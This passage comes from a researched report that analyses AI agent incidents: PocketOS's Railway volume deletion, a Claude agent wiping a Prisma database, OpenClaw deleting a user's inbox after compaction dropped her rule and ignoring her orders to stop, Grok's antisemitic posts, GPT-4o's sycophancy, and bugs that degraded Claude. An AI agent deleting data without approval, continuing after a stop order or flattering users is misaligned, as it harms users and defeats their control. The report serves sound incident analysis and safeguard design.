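PocketOS could have moved the token in minutes, but only if someone had realised what it could do. Crane says he would never have stored it if he had known. He had less excuse for relying on backups in the same volume, because Railway's documentation stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". A better arrangement was easily available, and in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one customer reports adding a ready-made backup template to a project after reading Crane's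 post.

Railway had the clearest warning. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer with two conflicting volumes deleted the wrong one through the same API request and lost production data. In the thread about that loss, antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletions made through the dashboard, the company's website for customers, could be undone for 48 hours, but that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". The reply doesn't mention the disaster backups that later rescued PocketOS.

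Railway also already had most of the fix. An earlier technical post by Abdelwahab includes simplified code for deleting volumes that delays deletion by default. To extend the delay to the API, Railway had to connect an old route to this existing process. Requiring confirmation would have been more disruptive, because customers' automated scripts rely on the API to carry out requests without it. With a delay, most scripts can work as before.

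### What the companies changed

By Tuesday 28 April, four days after the deletion, Railway had also applied the 48-hour delay to the API and the backups. Tom's Hardware read Railway's post as admitting some fault. Cooper told ABC News that the improvements under discussion with Crane had all been in development before the incident. This makes the speed of the response less impressive, but it supports the view that Railway could have acted earlier.

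Railway's other measures would have helped PocketOS less. The company promised to revisit how customers choose a token's access. Cooper also promoted a product called Guardrails, but its two policies at the time restricted public web addresses and network proxies, and neither would have stopped a volume deletion. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears to have announced a change in response to the incident.

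Crane's demands are also mostly about safeguards. He wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, tokens limited to specific operations, and backups stored elsewhere. He thinks a written rule for the model is only advice, and that the systems that receive its commands have to enforce limits. He left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post.

### Railway or PocketOS?

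For a single customer, moving the token took the least work of any remedy in the table. As with the invented shops, the answer changes when many customers share a remedy. If Railway's change took 80 hours of engineering and each customer needed an hour to check and secure its tokens (both figures are invented), Railway's remedy would take less work in total once there were more than 80 customers. Customers would also have to repeat the check whenever they created a new token, and would first have to learn what Railway already knew, that a token for domains could delete a database.

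Someone in the forum thread disagreed, writing that customers should be fine if they don't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". This is sound advice, but it wouldn't have helped the 13 April customer, who chose the wrong volume to delete. A delay covers both mistakes, so Railway could have prevented such losses with the least work overall, even though PocketOS could have avoided its own loss with less.

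### Did the fix protect anyone else?

Railway's change protects only Railway's customers, and only when someone deletes a whole volume. Later reports from 2026 describe agents destroying data in other ways.

In late July, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal website. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) treats this as the developer's report, and it remains an allegation. The developer had given the agent direct access to a production database at Supabase, another hosting company. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the agent was using Prisma, a tool for changing a database's structure. Some Prisma commands need a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that the tool erases at the start of each run. The agent entered the production database's address as the shadow database's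 address, and Prisma reset all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

Railway's delay wouldn't have helped here even if Railway had hosted the data, because the volume survives when a program empties the tables inside it. The fix came from Prisma. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls such losses "tool failures" and says that warnings don't work on agents, partly because the error messages often include the option that overrides them. Prisma already blocked agents from running its most destructive commands until a person consented. But it still erased the shadow database without asking, and its documentation could only warn users not to enter the production database's address in the shadow database setting. Madden is promoting a new product, but Prisma 8 does prevent data loss by this route for developers who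 upgrade, because it removes the shadow database.

In September, another developer alleged that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The developer's Reddit post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. According to InternetUA's more detailed account, *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 Windows links to the live files, and during a clean-up the agent followed them and deleted what it found. The project's stored history was also lost. A French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, traces the damage to a clean-up script that the agent had written. By the definitions used here, that would be flawed learned generalisation rather than a software fault, since the model produced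 the script. The deletion happened on the developer's computer, so no hosting company could have delayed it.

The October case probably doesn't belong on the list. On 14 October the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had erased the edited second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated the claim with its sourcing, and *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) described it as disputed on the first day. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) attributes the loss to human error in the subheading and to an AI agent in the text. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found human error and no AI involvement. TV4 also said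 that a backup had failed; a working one would have saved the season no matter who deleted it.

Leaving October aside, Anthropic trained the model in all three cases. A model that reliably checked what a command would destroy could have prevented the PocketOS deletion and, if the reports are accurate, the July and September deletions, each on a different system. This is a good argument that Anthropic is the party that could prevent the whole class of accidents. But nobody has shown what such reliability would take or how soon it could arrive. If the July report is true, the problem persisted in Opus 5, which is newer than the model that deleted PocketOS's data. Since nobody counts the tasks that agents complete safely, we can't tell whether the newer model made such accidents rarer. Railway, by contrast, could close its own gap within days.

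### Coding the case

| | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Supported origin | Flawed learned generalisation (probable) |
| Missing safeguard | Delayed deletion through the API; tokens limited by operation; separate recent backup |
| Main fix, and who made it | 48-hour delay on API deletions, by Railway |
| Other cheap fixes | Token out of the agent's reach, backups elsewhere (PocketOS); approval for destructive requests (Cursor) |
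| Party the rule names | Anthropic |
| Cheapest preventer | Railway |
| Prediction | Miss |

The July and September reports stay uncoded, because each depends on a single developer's account.

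## The OpenClaw inbox deletion: an instruction that may have been lost

In the OpenClaw incident, two months before the PocketOS agent deleted the volume, the user had given her agent a clear rule, but the agent may have lost it before acting. Nobody has suggested that the PocketOS agent had lost its instructions.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through a chat app. On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that her OpenClaw had begun deleting her inbox after she told it to "confirm before acting". The programmer Simon Willison copied her posts to his weblog and described her screenshot, and his entry is the fullest record of her words (Willison 2026).

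### What Yue reported

Yue had asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". She wrote that this had worked well on her "toy inbox", and The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* says it had done so for weeks. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older conversation with a summary. She believed the agent lost her instruction then. Tom's Hardware adds that the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she told it to check this inbox "too".

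The screenshot shows commands with comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed its processes.

Accounts of the damage vary. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that the agent deleted Yue's "entire inbox". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it "attempted to delete" emails. The agent later reported that it had trashed some emails and archived others, hundreds in total. Most of the damage was probably reversible. The commands ran through a Gmail tool, and according to Google's *Restore a user's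 permanently deleted email*, deleted messages stay in the trash for 30 days. Archived messages leave the inbox but stay in the account. Nobody seems to have reported whether Yue got everything back.

### How compaction can drop a rule

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During a long session the harness keeps adding messages, commands and results to that text. In OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the project describes what happens when the window is nearly full:

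1. The harness has the older part of the conversation summarised.
2. It saves the summary in the session's transcript and keeps the recent messages as they were.
3. The model continues from the summary and the recent messages. The full history stays on disk, but the model no longer sees it.

Reading emails to judge them quickly fills an agent's context window. By the time Yue's agent had read enough to trigger compaction, her instruction was probably among the older messages. Her toy inbox presumably never filled the window. If so, those weeks of success showed that the agent would follow an instruction that was still in its context, but not that the instruction would remain there after older messages were summarized.

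Summaries tend to preserve what an agent needs to continue its task, such as the goal, the progress so far and the next steps, but they can easily leave out a rule about what not to do. If a summary omits a file's contents, the agent can read the file again, but as *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out, it has nowhere else to find a rule given in conversation. In the real coding sessions that the paper examined, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

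### Three readings and the reruns that would separate them

Yue attributes the deletion to the harness losing her instruction, which suggests a software fault. Others could argue that she gave a standing rule in a form that wouldn't persist, which would be a flawed specification. They could also argue that the model should have asked before deleting hundreds of emails, even if it no longer had the rule, which would be flawed learned generalisation. Testing each explanation would require a different rerun of the task.

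| Reading | Change one thing and rerun | Supported if | Refuted if | Record needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | Put Yue's sentence back into the summary | Deletions stop, and the code was meant to keep such rules | The summary already had the sentence, or deletions continue | The summary; OpenClaw version and settings |
| Flawed specification | Put the rule in a file that OpenClaw adds to the prompt | Deletions stop, and compaction had worked as designed | Deletions continue | Everything Yue told the agent, in chat and in files |
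| Flawed learned generalisation | Keep the summary, but use a model that has learned to ask before bulk deletions | The new model asks | The new model deletes too | The text the model saw before its first deletion; the model's name |

Every rerun would have to start from the same mailbox. It would also need repeats and a placebo, as in Canale and Soulis's experiment.

Hardly any of these records are public. Yue published her instruction, a few minutes of the chat and an exchange from afterwards. OpenClaw's code is open, but the summary, the rest of the transcript and her settings are not public. The AI Incident Database does not name the model, and PC Gamer wondered whether the episode happened at all. If OpenClaw saved the transcript as its documentation describes, Yue could do the most useful check without rerunning the agent, by opening the transcript to see whether the summary contained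 her rule.

#### Did the harness lose the instruction?

The best evidence comes from an imitation of the incident. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not act until told to. They used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and a compaction prompt chosen to match the incident. After compaction, a scripted user told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion.

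The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. The summary had dropped the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37 percent). It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8 percent). These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions shared only 20 summaries.

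Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran a cleaner version of the test with a company policy instead of an inbox rule. The model GLM-5.1 broke the policy 60 percent of the time when the summary omitted it, but never when it was restored to the same summary. Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, and found that violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it.

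These experiments make it likely that Yue's agent had lost the rule, though neither used her model or her mailbox. They don't establish a software fault, because compaction is supposed to discard detail. OpenClaw's *Compaction* (2026), in a copy with text dated January, describes it as a way to stay within the limit. It would be a software fault if a bug cut her sentence off before the summariser received it. If the summariser was instructed to keep the user's rules and left this one out, the flaw would lie in what that model had learned. The compaction prompt might also have asked only for goals and progress. In that case, a summariser that followed the prompt correctly would still have dropped the rule, and the flawed specification would be OpenClaw's.

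#### Was it Yue's specification?

Yue could have put the rule in one of the workspace files that OpenClaw adds to the model's prompt, where it would have been safer. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when a policy was in the system message, a block of instructions that many harnesses do not summarize. When the same policy was an ordinary user instruction, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points.

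But a careful clerk told "don't action until I tell you to" would have waited, however many emails there were. The instruction was adequate by the definition used here, and moving it to a file would have worked around the harness's weakness.

Another of her instructions could still have been at fault. If she sent a later message that sounded like approval, or one of the agent's files contained an instruction to finish tasks without asking, the agent might have gone ahead while following its instructions faithfully. It was already archiving mail elsewhere, which makes a mix-up easier to imagine. Only the full transcript and the files could settle this.

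#### Should the model have asked anyway?

Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her telling it not to act without approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Yue's question repeated the instruction, so the agent could have produced this answer from the question alone. The reply therefore doesn't show that the agent still had the instruction while it was deleting, and the instruction may have been lost by then. The reply is no better as evidence than the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked.

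The experiment with 460 emails offers better support for this reading. When the researchers restated the rule just after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one case it wrote a statement that resembled approval and then acted on it. In another it asked for confirmation while already sending the delete command. The rule was visible in those sessions, so repairing the summary would not have prevented the deletions.

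It is harder to know what to expect of a model that has lost the rule. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) recommends asking before high-impact actions when the criteria are ambiguous. Asking would have protected Yue. But in one session of the inbox experiment, the summary had changed the job to deleting promotional and spam emails, so someone who read only that summary would have seen nothing to ask about. Whether Yue's agent should have asked depends on what its summary said, and that summary has not been published.

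### Why the agent didn't stop

Yue's orders to stop failed because none of them matched what OpenClaw's harness recognised as a stop command. OpenClaw's public code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the harness had recognised the command "/stop" and six words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt), and that it acted on a word only if the message contained nothing else. PC Gamer reproduces a reply telling her that "stop" alone would have worked.

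OpenClaw's developers soon added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list of phrases that stop a run. They then added "do not do that" in test version 2026.2.24, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), so all three of her orders would now work. A fixed list will still miss other wordings. For example, the current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* doesn't include "stop deleting my email".

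This was a missing safeguard rather than a software fault, because the code matched exactly the words its developers had chosen. It also wasn't the origin of the incident, since the deletions had begun before Yue tried to stop them. It tells us little about the model, because the harness may have held her messages until the run ended, so that the model couldn't act on them. If the model did receive them during the run, carrying on with the deletions would be strong evidence of flawed learned generalisation. The transcript would show when the messages reached it.

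### Would one cheap fix have served under every reading?

Pinning means that the harness keeps a user's rules outside the summary and adds them back after each compaction. Chen's version took only about 47 tokens. Wang, Zhang and their colleagues had a small model collect the rules as the user wrote them, and more than 90 percent survived. Pinning would help if the harness lost the rule or if Yue worded it in a way that was easily lost. It would help less if the model was inclined to ignore a rule that was still in its context. Chen reports no violations with pinning in seven models, but each of those tests ended in a single action. An agent working through an inbox has many more chances to break a rule, as the 13 sessions with a restated rule suggest.

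Under all three readings, a better stop control would have saved the emails that the agent hadn't yet reached, but only because Yue was watching.

Reversible deletion also limits the damage whatever the origin of the failure, and Gmail already had it. This is probably the main reason Yue's loss was so much smaller than PocketOS's might have been, though she still had hundreds of messages to sort out.

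Restricting the delete command itself could have kept the whole inbox untouched under every reading, which none of these three remedies would have done. Yue wanted only suggestions, so read-only access to this inbox would have been enough. Alternatively, OpenClaw's code could require the user's approval before any bulk deletion. Its release notes mention approval settings for commands, but Yue's configuration isn't public.

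Yue might have been able to set up read-only access in minutes, and she called the episode a "rookie mistake". But her trial was unlikely to warn her about compaction, and other users would each have to take the same precaution. OpenClaw's developers knew that their harness discarded old conversation and that it could delete mail. They could build an approval step once for everyone, though it would occasionally interrupt users. So under all three readings, the developers could probably have prevented the deletion with the least total effort and inconvenience, although nobody has published what such a step would cost.

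### Coding the case

| | OpenClaw, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Supported origin | Inconclusive; the agent probably lost the rule in compaction, but this need not be a software fault |
| Missing safeguard | Enforced approval before bulk deletion; stop control that recognises ordinary wording |
| Main fix, and who made it | More stop phrases, by OpenClaw |
| Other cheap fixes | Pinned rules (OpenClaw); read-only access (Yue) |
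| Party the rule names | OpenClaw for a software fault; Yue for a flaw in her instructions; the unnamed model developer for flawed learned generalisation |
| Cheapest preventer | OpenClaw (probable) |
| Prediction | Undecided: a hit for a software fault, a miss for a flaw in Yue's instructions or in the model alone |

If the case turned out to have two origins, one of them a software fault, the prediction would be a partial hit.

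## Grok's July 2025 posts: a flawed instruction described as a code problem

Yue's agent probably lost a rule it needed. xAI, which makes Grok, said its model had the opposite problem, with instructions the company had retired getting back into the text the model read. xAI had the exact wording and could test it, which no outsider could do for the inbox deletion.

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Anyone on X can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. Grok only wrote replies, so it wasn't acting as an agent in the sense used so far. The case is still useful because xAI's postmortem is more detailed than anything Replit, Amazon or OpenClaw published. It identifies the wording of the instructions xAI blamed, and agent makers write the same kind of instructions.

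### Sixteen hours on X

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. On 8 July Grok's account praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes about surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Members of Congress wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). Some of the worst replies were about "Cindy Steinberg", apparently an invented person, whose account had seemed to celebrate the deaths of children in the Texas floods.

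xAI explained itself late on Friday 11 July, in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to a "code path" upstream of @grok began adding the retired instructions. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and switched the account's replies off at about 3:13 pm. That comes to a little over 16 hours, which agrees with the figure xAI gives.

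### Finding the lines by ablation

The statement prints the whole list of eleven instructions. Most look harmless, such as the ones about replying in the language of the post and leaving out links. xAI blamed three:

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already contained.

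xAI said these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce any leaning already in a thread, including hate speech.

xAI identified the three lines through "multiple ablations and experiments", in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces. An ablation removes one part of a system and reruns the rest to see what changes. For a prompt, an investigator would collect the posts that had set Grok off and have the model answer each one several times with all eleven lines in place. The investigator would then delete one line and repeat the exercise. If the bad replies become much rarer, that line contributed. This is the counterfactual test applied line by line, and it is cheap because nobody has to retrain the model.

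Deleting one line at a time can miss a cause when either of two lines could produce the harm on its own. Testing every combination of eleven lines would take 2¹¹, or 2,048, versions of the prompt. Testing all 55 pairs would catch most overlaps with far less work. xAI hasn't published which combinations it tried, how often each version misbehaved, or whether the harm needed all three lines together.

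The statement also misquotes the instruction it printed. When it explains the harm, it quotes the instruction as "follow the tone and context" of the user, but the printed line says to understand the tone and reflect it. "Follow" makes the line sound more like an order to imitate.

After deleting the instructions, xAI replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies and confirmed that the problem was gone. This is better evidence than any other company in these cases has offered. But xAI also "refactored the entire system", and the statement doesn't make clear whether the replay tested the deletion alone.

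### Why xAI could call it a code change

Grok's harness gives the model the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), along with the post and its surrounding thread. The July update made the harness attach the wrong instructions. xAI could therefore truthfully blame a code change and say the cause was independent of the language model, since nobody had retrained it. But the failure also depended on what the instructions said, because hardly anyone would have noticed if the harness had attached a retired list of spelling rules instead.

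People summarised the same event in different ways. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed a faulty system prompt. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* reports that Musk gave two explanations within days. He blamed a "system prompt regression" on X, and he called Grok "too eager to please" on a livestream, which is a criticism of the model.

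Outsiders first blamed a different instruction. xAI publishes some of Grok's prompts, and over the holiday weekend it had added a line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) and Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) both connected that line with the posts, and Michigan Public noted that xAI removed it on the Tuesday of the posts. Willison made the same guess, but later pointed out that the lines in the postmortem had never appeared in the prompts xAI published. People outside xAI could not have found those lines by reading the public prompts, and they cannot now confirm that the lines caused the posts.

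### Two repairs that would each have worked

If xAI's account is right, repairing the code would have prevented the posts, because the retired list would never have reached the model. The code did something its developers didn't intend, so the failure counts as a software fault.

Rewriting the instructions would probably have worked too. If the retired line had told Grok to match a post's language and formality but never its hostility to a group of people, the line's accidental return would have been a nuisance at most. This supports classifying the failure as a flawed specification, though less firmly, because the careful clerk test gives a mixed result. A clerk told to reflect the tone of each post and not to fear giving offence might well answer a bigot in the bigot's own style, but few would go on to praise Hitler. The echoing followed from the instructions, but the content of the worst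 replies came partly from the model.

Some users were deliberately provoking Grok, so the failure may have been an adversarial compromise. In the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025), Stanford law professor Nate Persily asks whether the rants came from mass prodding or from instructions that were flawed all along. Prodding can explain individual posts, especially since messages to Grok could contain instructions that other readers didn't see, but it can't easily explain the whole outburst, because Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references nobody had asked for.

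### Would another model have obeyed harmlessly?

To test for flawed learned generalisation, we would keep all eleven lines and change the model. Nobody seems to have published that experiment, although the lines are now public and a rough version would cost little to run.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, relays reports that the private version of Grok, which people use in a separate tab, behaved normally while the public account did not. xAI also says that no other service using its models was affected. The behavior evidently depended on something in the public account's instructions or surroundings. But the model's training could still have left a weakness that stayed hidden until those instructions were added.

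Mowshowitz was very confident that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, likewise argued that a prompt tweak can't push other models into Nazism. Willison added that even if the prompt did set Grok off, its reaction suggested that xAI was looser about safety than other companies. All three wrote before the postmortem, so they weren't judging the lines that xAI eventually named. The experts who spoke to CNN thought xAI's choices about training and rewards were a likely cause, but they had no direct knowledge of those choices. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read suspects a combination of a badly phrased prompt and altered training data.

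Models differ in how they handle such material. In a January 2026 Anti-Defamation League study, summarised by Tom's Guide, Claude scored highest at countering antisemitic and extremist content, at 80, and Grok scored lowest. The study tested a later Grok on a different task, so it only makes the generalisation reading more plausible. Grok's training could also limit a prompt's effect. The Decoder reports that when the New York Times tested a series of prompt changes, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, but still leaned left on social topics such as abortion.

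The timing of some earlier replies may conflict with xAI's explanation. Mowshowitz describes replies about Jewish executives in Hollywood, which he places after the holiday upgrade but before the worst of the outburst, without giving dates. If Grok wrote them before 11 pm on 7 July, the retired instructions can't have caused them, and something else in the upgrade must have contributed. CBS News also found that Grok admitted it had misidentified "Steinberg" and then resumed its antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. Grok could still have been imitating the thread, because the earlier posts remained in view, but a tendency in the model could also explain this.

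### Earlier warnings

xAI had reason to expect trouble from its prompts. In February 2025, X users spotted a new line telling Grok to ignore sources which accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it at once and blamed an employee, as Fortune (2025) reported. The same month, Willison passed on a demonstration that anyone could plant instructions for Grok in an ordinary post on X.

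In May someone changed Grok's system prompt to dictate an answer on a political topic. For several hours Grok brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a video of a cat, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" but didn't name the person or explain the motive. The new text instructed Grok to do what it did, so the specification was flawed by this report's definitions, unless the editor was deliberately acting against xAI, in which case adversarial compromise fits better. Informed Comment (2025) describes how independent researchers then produced similar answers by putting comparable text before their own questions. Their experiment shows that adding the text is enough to cause the behaviour. It complements an ablation, which removes a line to test whether the behaviour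 depended on it.

After the May incident, xAI promised that nobody could change Grok's prompt without a review. The July instructions came through a code update, which a review of prompt edits could easily miss. The members of Congress asked which checks xAI had actually introduced.

An automatic check that compared the text about to be sent to the model with the approved prompt would have worked. So would a filter on Grok's replies before they appeared. By the evening of 8 July, xAI was already claiming to have taken action to block hate speech before Grok posted, so a first version of the filter can't have needed much work. The postmortem describes extensive tests, but mainly for connecting a new model to the account, and the July update didn't involve a new model.

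### When the flaw is in the reward

Companies also express what they want from a model through training rewards, where mistakes are harder to locate. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison found that post thin. He compared the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good outage report, except that the fault was a "personality bug".

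OpenAI's second postmortem gives more detail but is less certain. The update combined several changes, including some intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which could favour flattery because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Ezell and colleagues cite the case as one where the cause wasn't obvious even to the developer.

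An ablation would have taken much more work here than for Grok, because OpenAI has to retrain the model to remove a reward. Testing every combination of three changes would mean training and comparing eight models, and OpenAI had made more than three changes. It had tested the changes individually before release and liked the results, but individual tests can't reveal a problem that arises only when changes are combined. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy, so it would first have needed a reliable way to measure it.

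OpenAI stopped the harm without knowing the cause. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because it didn't want to destabilise the service. A rollback reverses every change at once, so it can show that the update caused the problem but not which part of the update did.

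The prompt change could mislead an investigator. It helped even though the flaw lay in the training, so a successful prompt edit doesn't prove that the prompt was at fault. Another example came within days of Grok's posts. When users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" jokes (Willison, 2025). The fix was again a change of wording, with xAI telling the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. The symptom resembled the earlier one, but the bad answer had come from a search.

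xAI named three lines within four days of the posts. A week after its release, OpenAI still had only a hypothesis. The difference in diagnosis hardly affects who could have prevented the harm. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and the company released it anyway because its measurements and user trials looked good. Waiting would have cost OpenAI a delay, which was cheap for a product that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put at 500 million weekly users. The people who set the rewards didn't need to know which one was wrong in order to hold the update back.

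### Coding the case

| | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Supported origin | Software fault and flawed specification (both probable); flawed learned generalisation possible |
| Missing safeguard | Filter on replies before they appear |
| Main fix, and who made it | Retired instructions and the code that added them deleted, by xAI |
| Other cheap fixes | Automatic comparison of the assembled prompt with the approved one (xAI) |
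| Party the rule names | xAI, as author of the instructions and owner of the code |
| Cheapest preventer | xAI, probably the group running @grok |
| Prediction | Probable hit |

This hit is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks, because xAI held every role except user, so the rule would have identified xAI under any of the four origins. As with Kiro, a fairer test is whether the rule identifies the right team. If the team running @grok wrote the instructions and maintained the code, the rule identifies it correctly. If a separate team owned the code, or if the model's training was also at fault, the rule also identifies a second team, and the hit is only partial. The GPT-4o update stays uncoded because OpenAI never isolated the flaw.

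## Claude's quality drops: software faults that looked like a worse model

xAI's staff noticed Grok's offensive replies by the next morning. When Anthropic's Claude models began doing worse work in 2025, and again in 2026, the company needed weeks to establish that anything was wrong. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saw much the same thing both times, an agent that had become less capable. Many suspected that Anthropic had weakened the model on purpose. Its two postmortems instead describe four bugs and two product decisions, and no change to the models themselves.

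### August and September 2025: three bugs at once

The quality of a model's answers depends partly on the software that sends each request to a computer, runs the model there and turns its output into text. Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip and sells it both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in this software.

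The routing bug sent some ordinary requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a version Anthropic was preparing, which could read a million tokens at once. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this much more common. Routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server would probably reach it again with the next message. Some people therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

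The output corruption bug came from a misconfiguration on servers that used Google's TPU chips. A model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one according to those probabilities. The misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so a Thai greeting could appear in an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in a program.

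The token selection bug could instead remove the most probable token from the draw. Before drawing, the software discards unlikely tokens, so it has to find the most probable ones across many chips. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and it added a workaround. It later traced the problem to calculations at two different levels of precision. In late August 2025, it fixed that problem and removed the workaround, which had also been masking a bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip. Without the workaround, the compiler's fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens could return badly wrong results. Whether it did depended on how many requests the chips were processing together and how the model was set up, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

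| Bug | Began | Models and share affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August; about 30% of Claude Code users at least once | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September; share unpublished | Change rolled back |
| Token selection | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5; possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; share unpublished | Change rolled back on 4 and 12 September; exact search instead of approximate |

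The 0.8 percent and 30 percent figures are compatible because programmers send many requests. If each request independently had a 0.8 percent chance of going wrong, someone who sent 100 would have a 55 percent chance of getting at least one bad answer.

Anthropic's early notices understated the problem. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* reproduces one in which Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1 to a software rollout it had already reversed. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs as resolved on 9 September, but three days later the company added that one of them had also affected Opus 3. The routing fix still hadn't fully reached Amazon's platform when Anthropic published the postmortem on 17 September.

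### Why Anthropic's tests missed the bugs

Anthropic ran benchmarks, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. Anthropic says this wasn't enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An agent might write a syntax error, correct it and still pass the test. The evaluations were also noisy, and each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms.

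The first complaints, in early August, looked like normal variation in user feedback. Treating them that way was understandable because, as Willison notes, complaints about degraded models often turn out to be unfounded. It is harder to excuse Anthropic for not immediately connecting the spike in negative reports on 29 August with the traffic change made that day.

Users still helped Anthropic detect the faults. Their reports persisted and grew in number, which led Anthropic to open an investigation in late August. Anthropic first saw the token selection bug in Haiku 3.5, and it rolled back the change for Opus 3 only after noticing user complaints that matched the bug. But users could describe only the symptoms, and finding the causes took access to the servers, the compiler and the history of changes.

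### March and April 2026: two decisions and a bug

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the 2026 complaints to Claude Code's harness and settings. People who used the model directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

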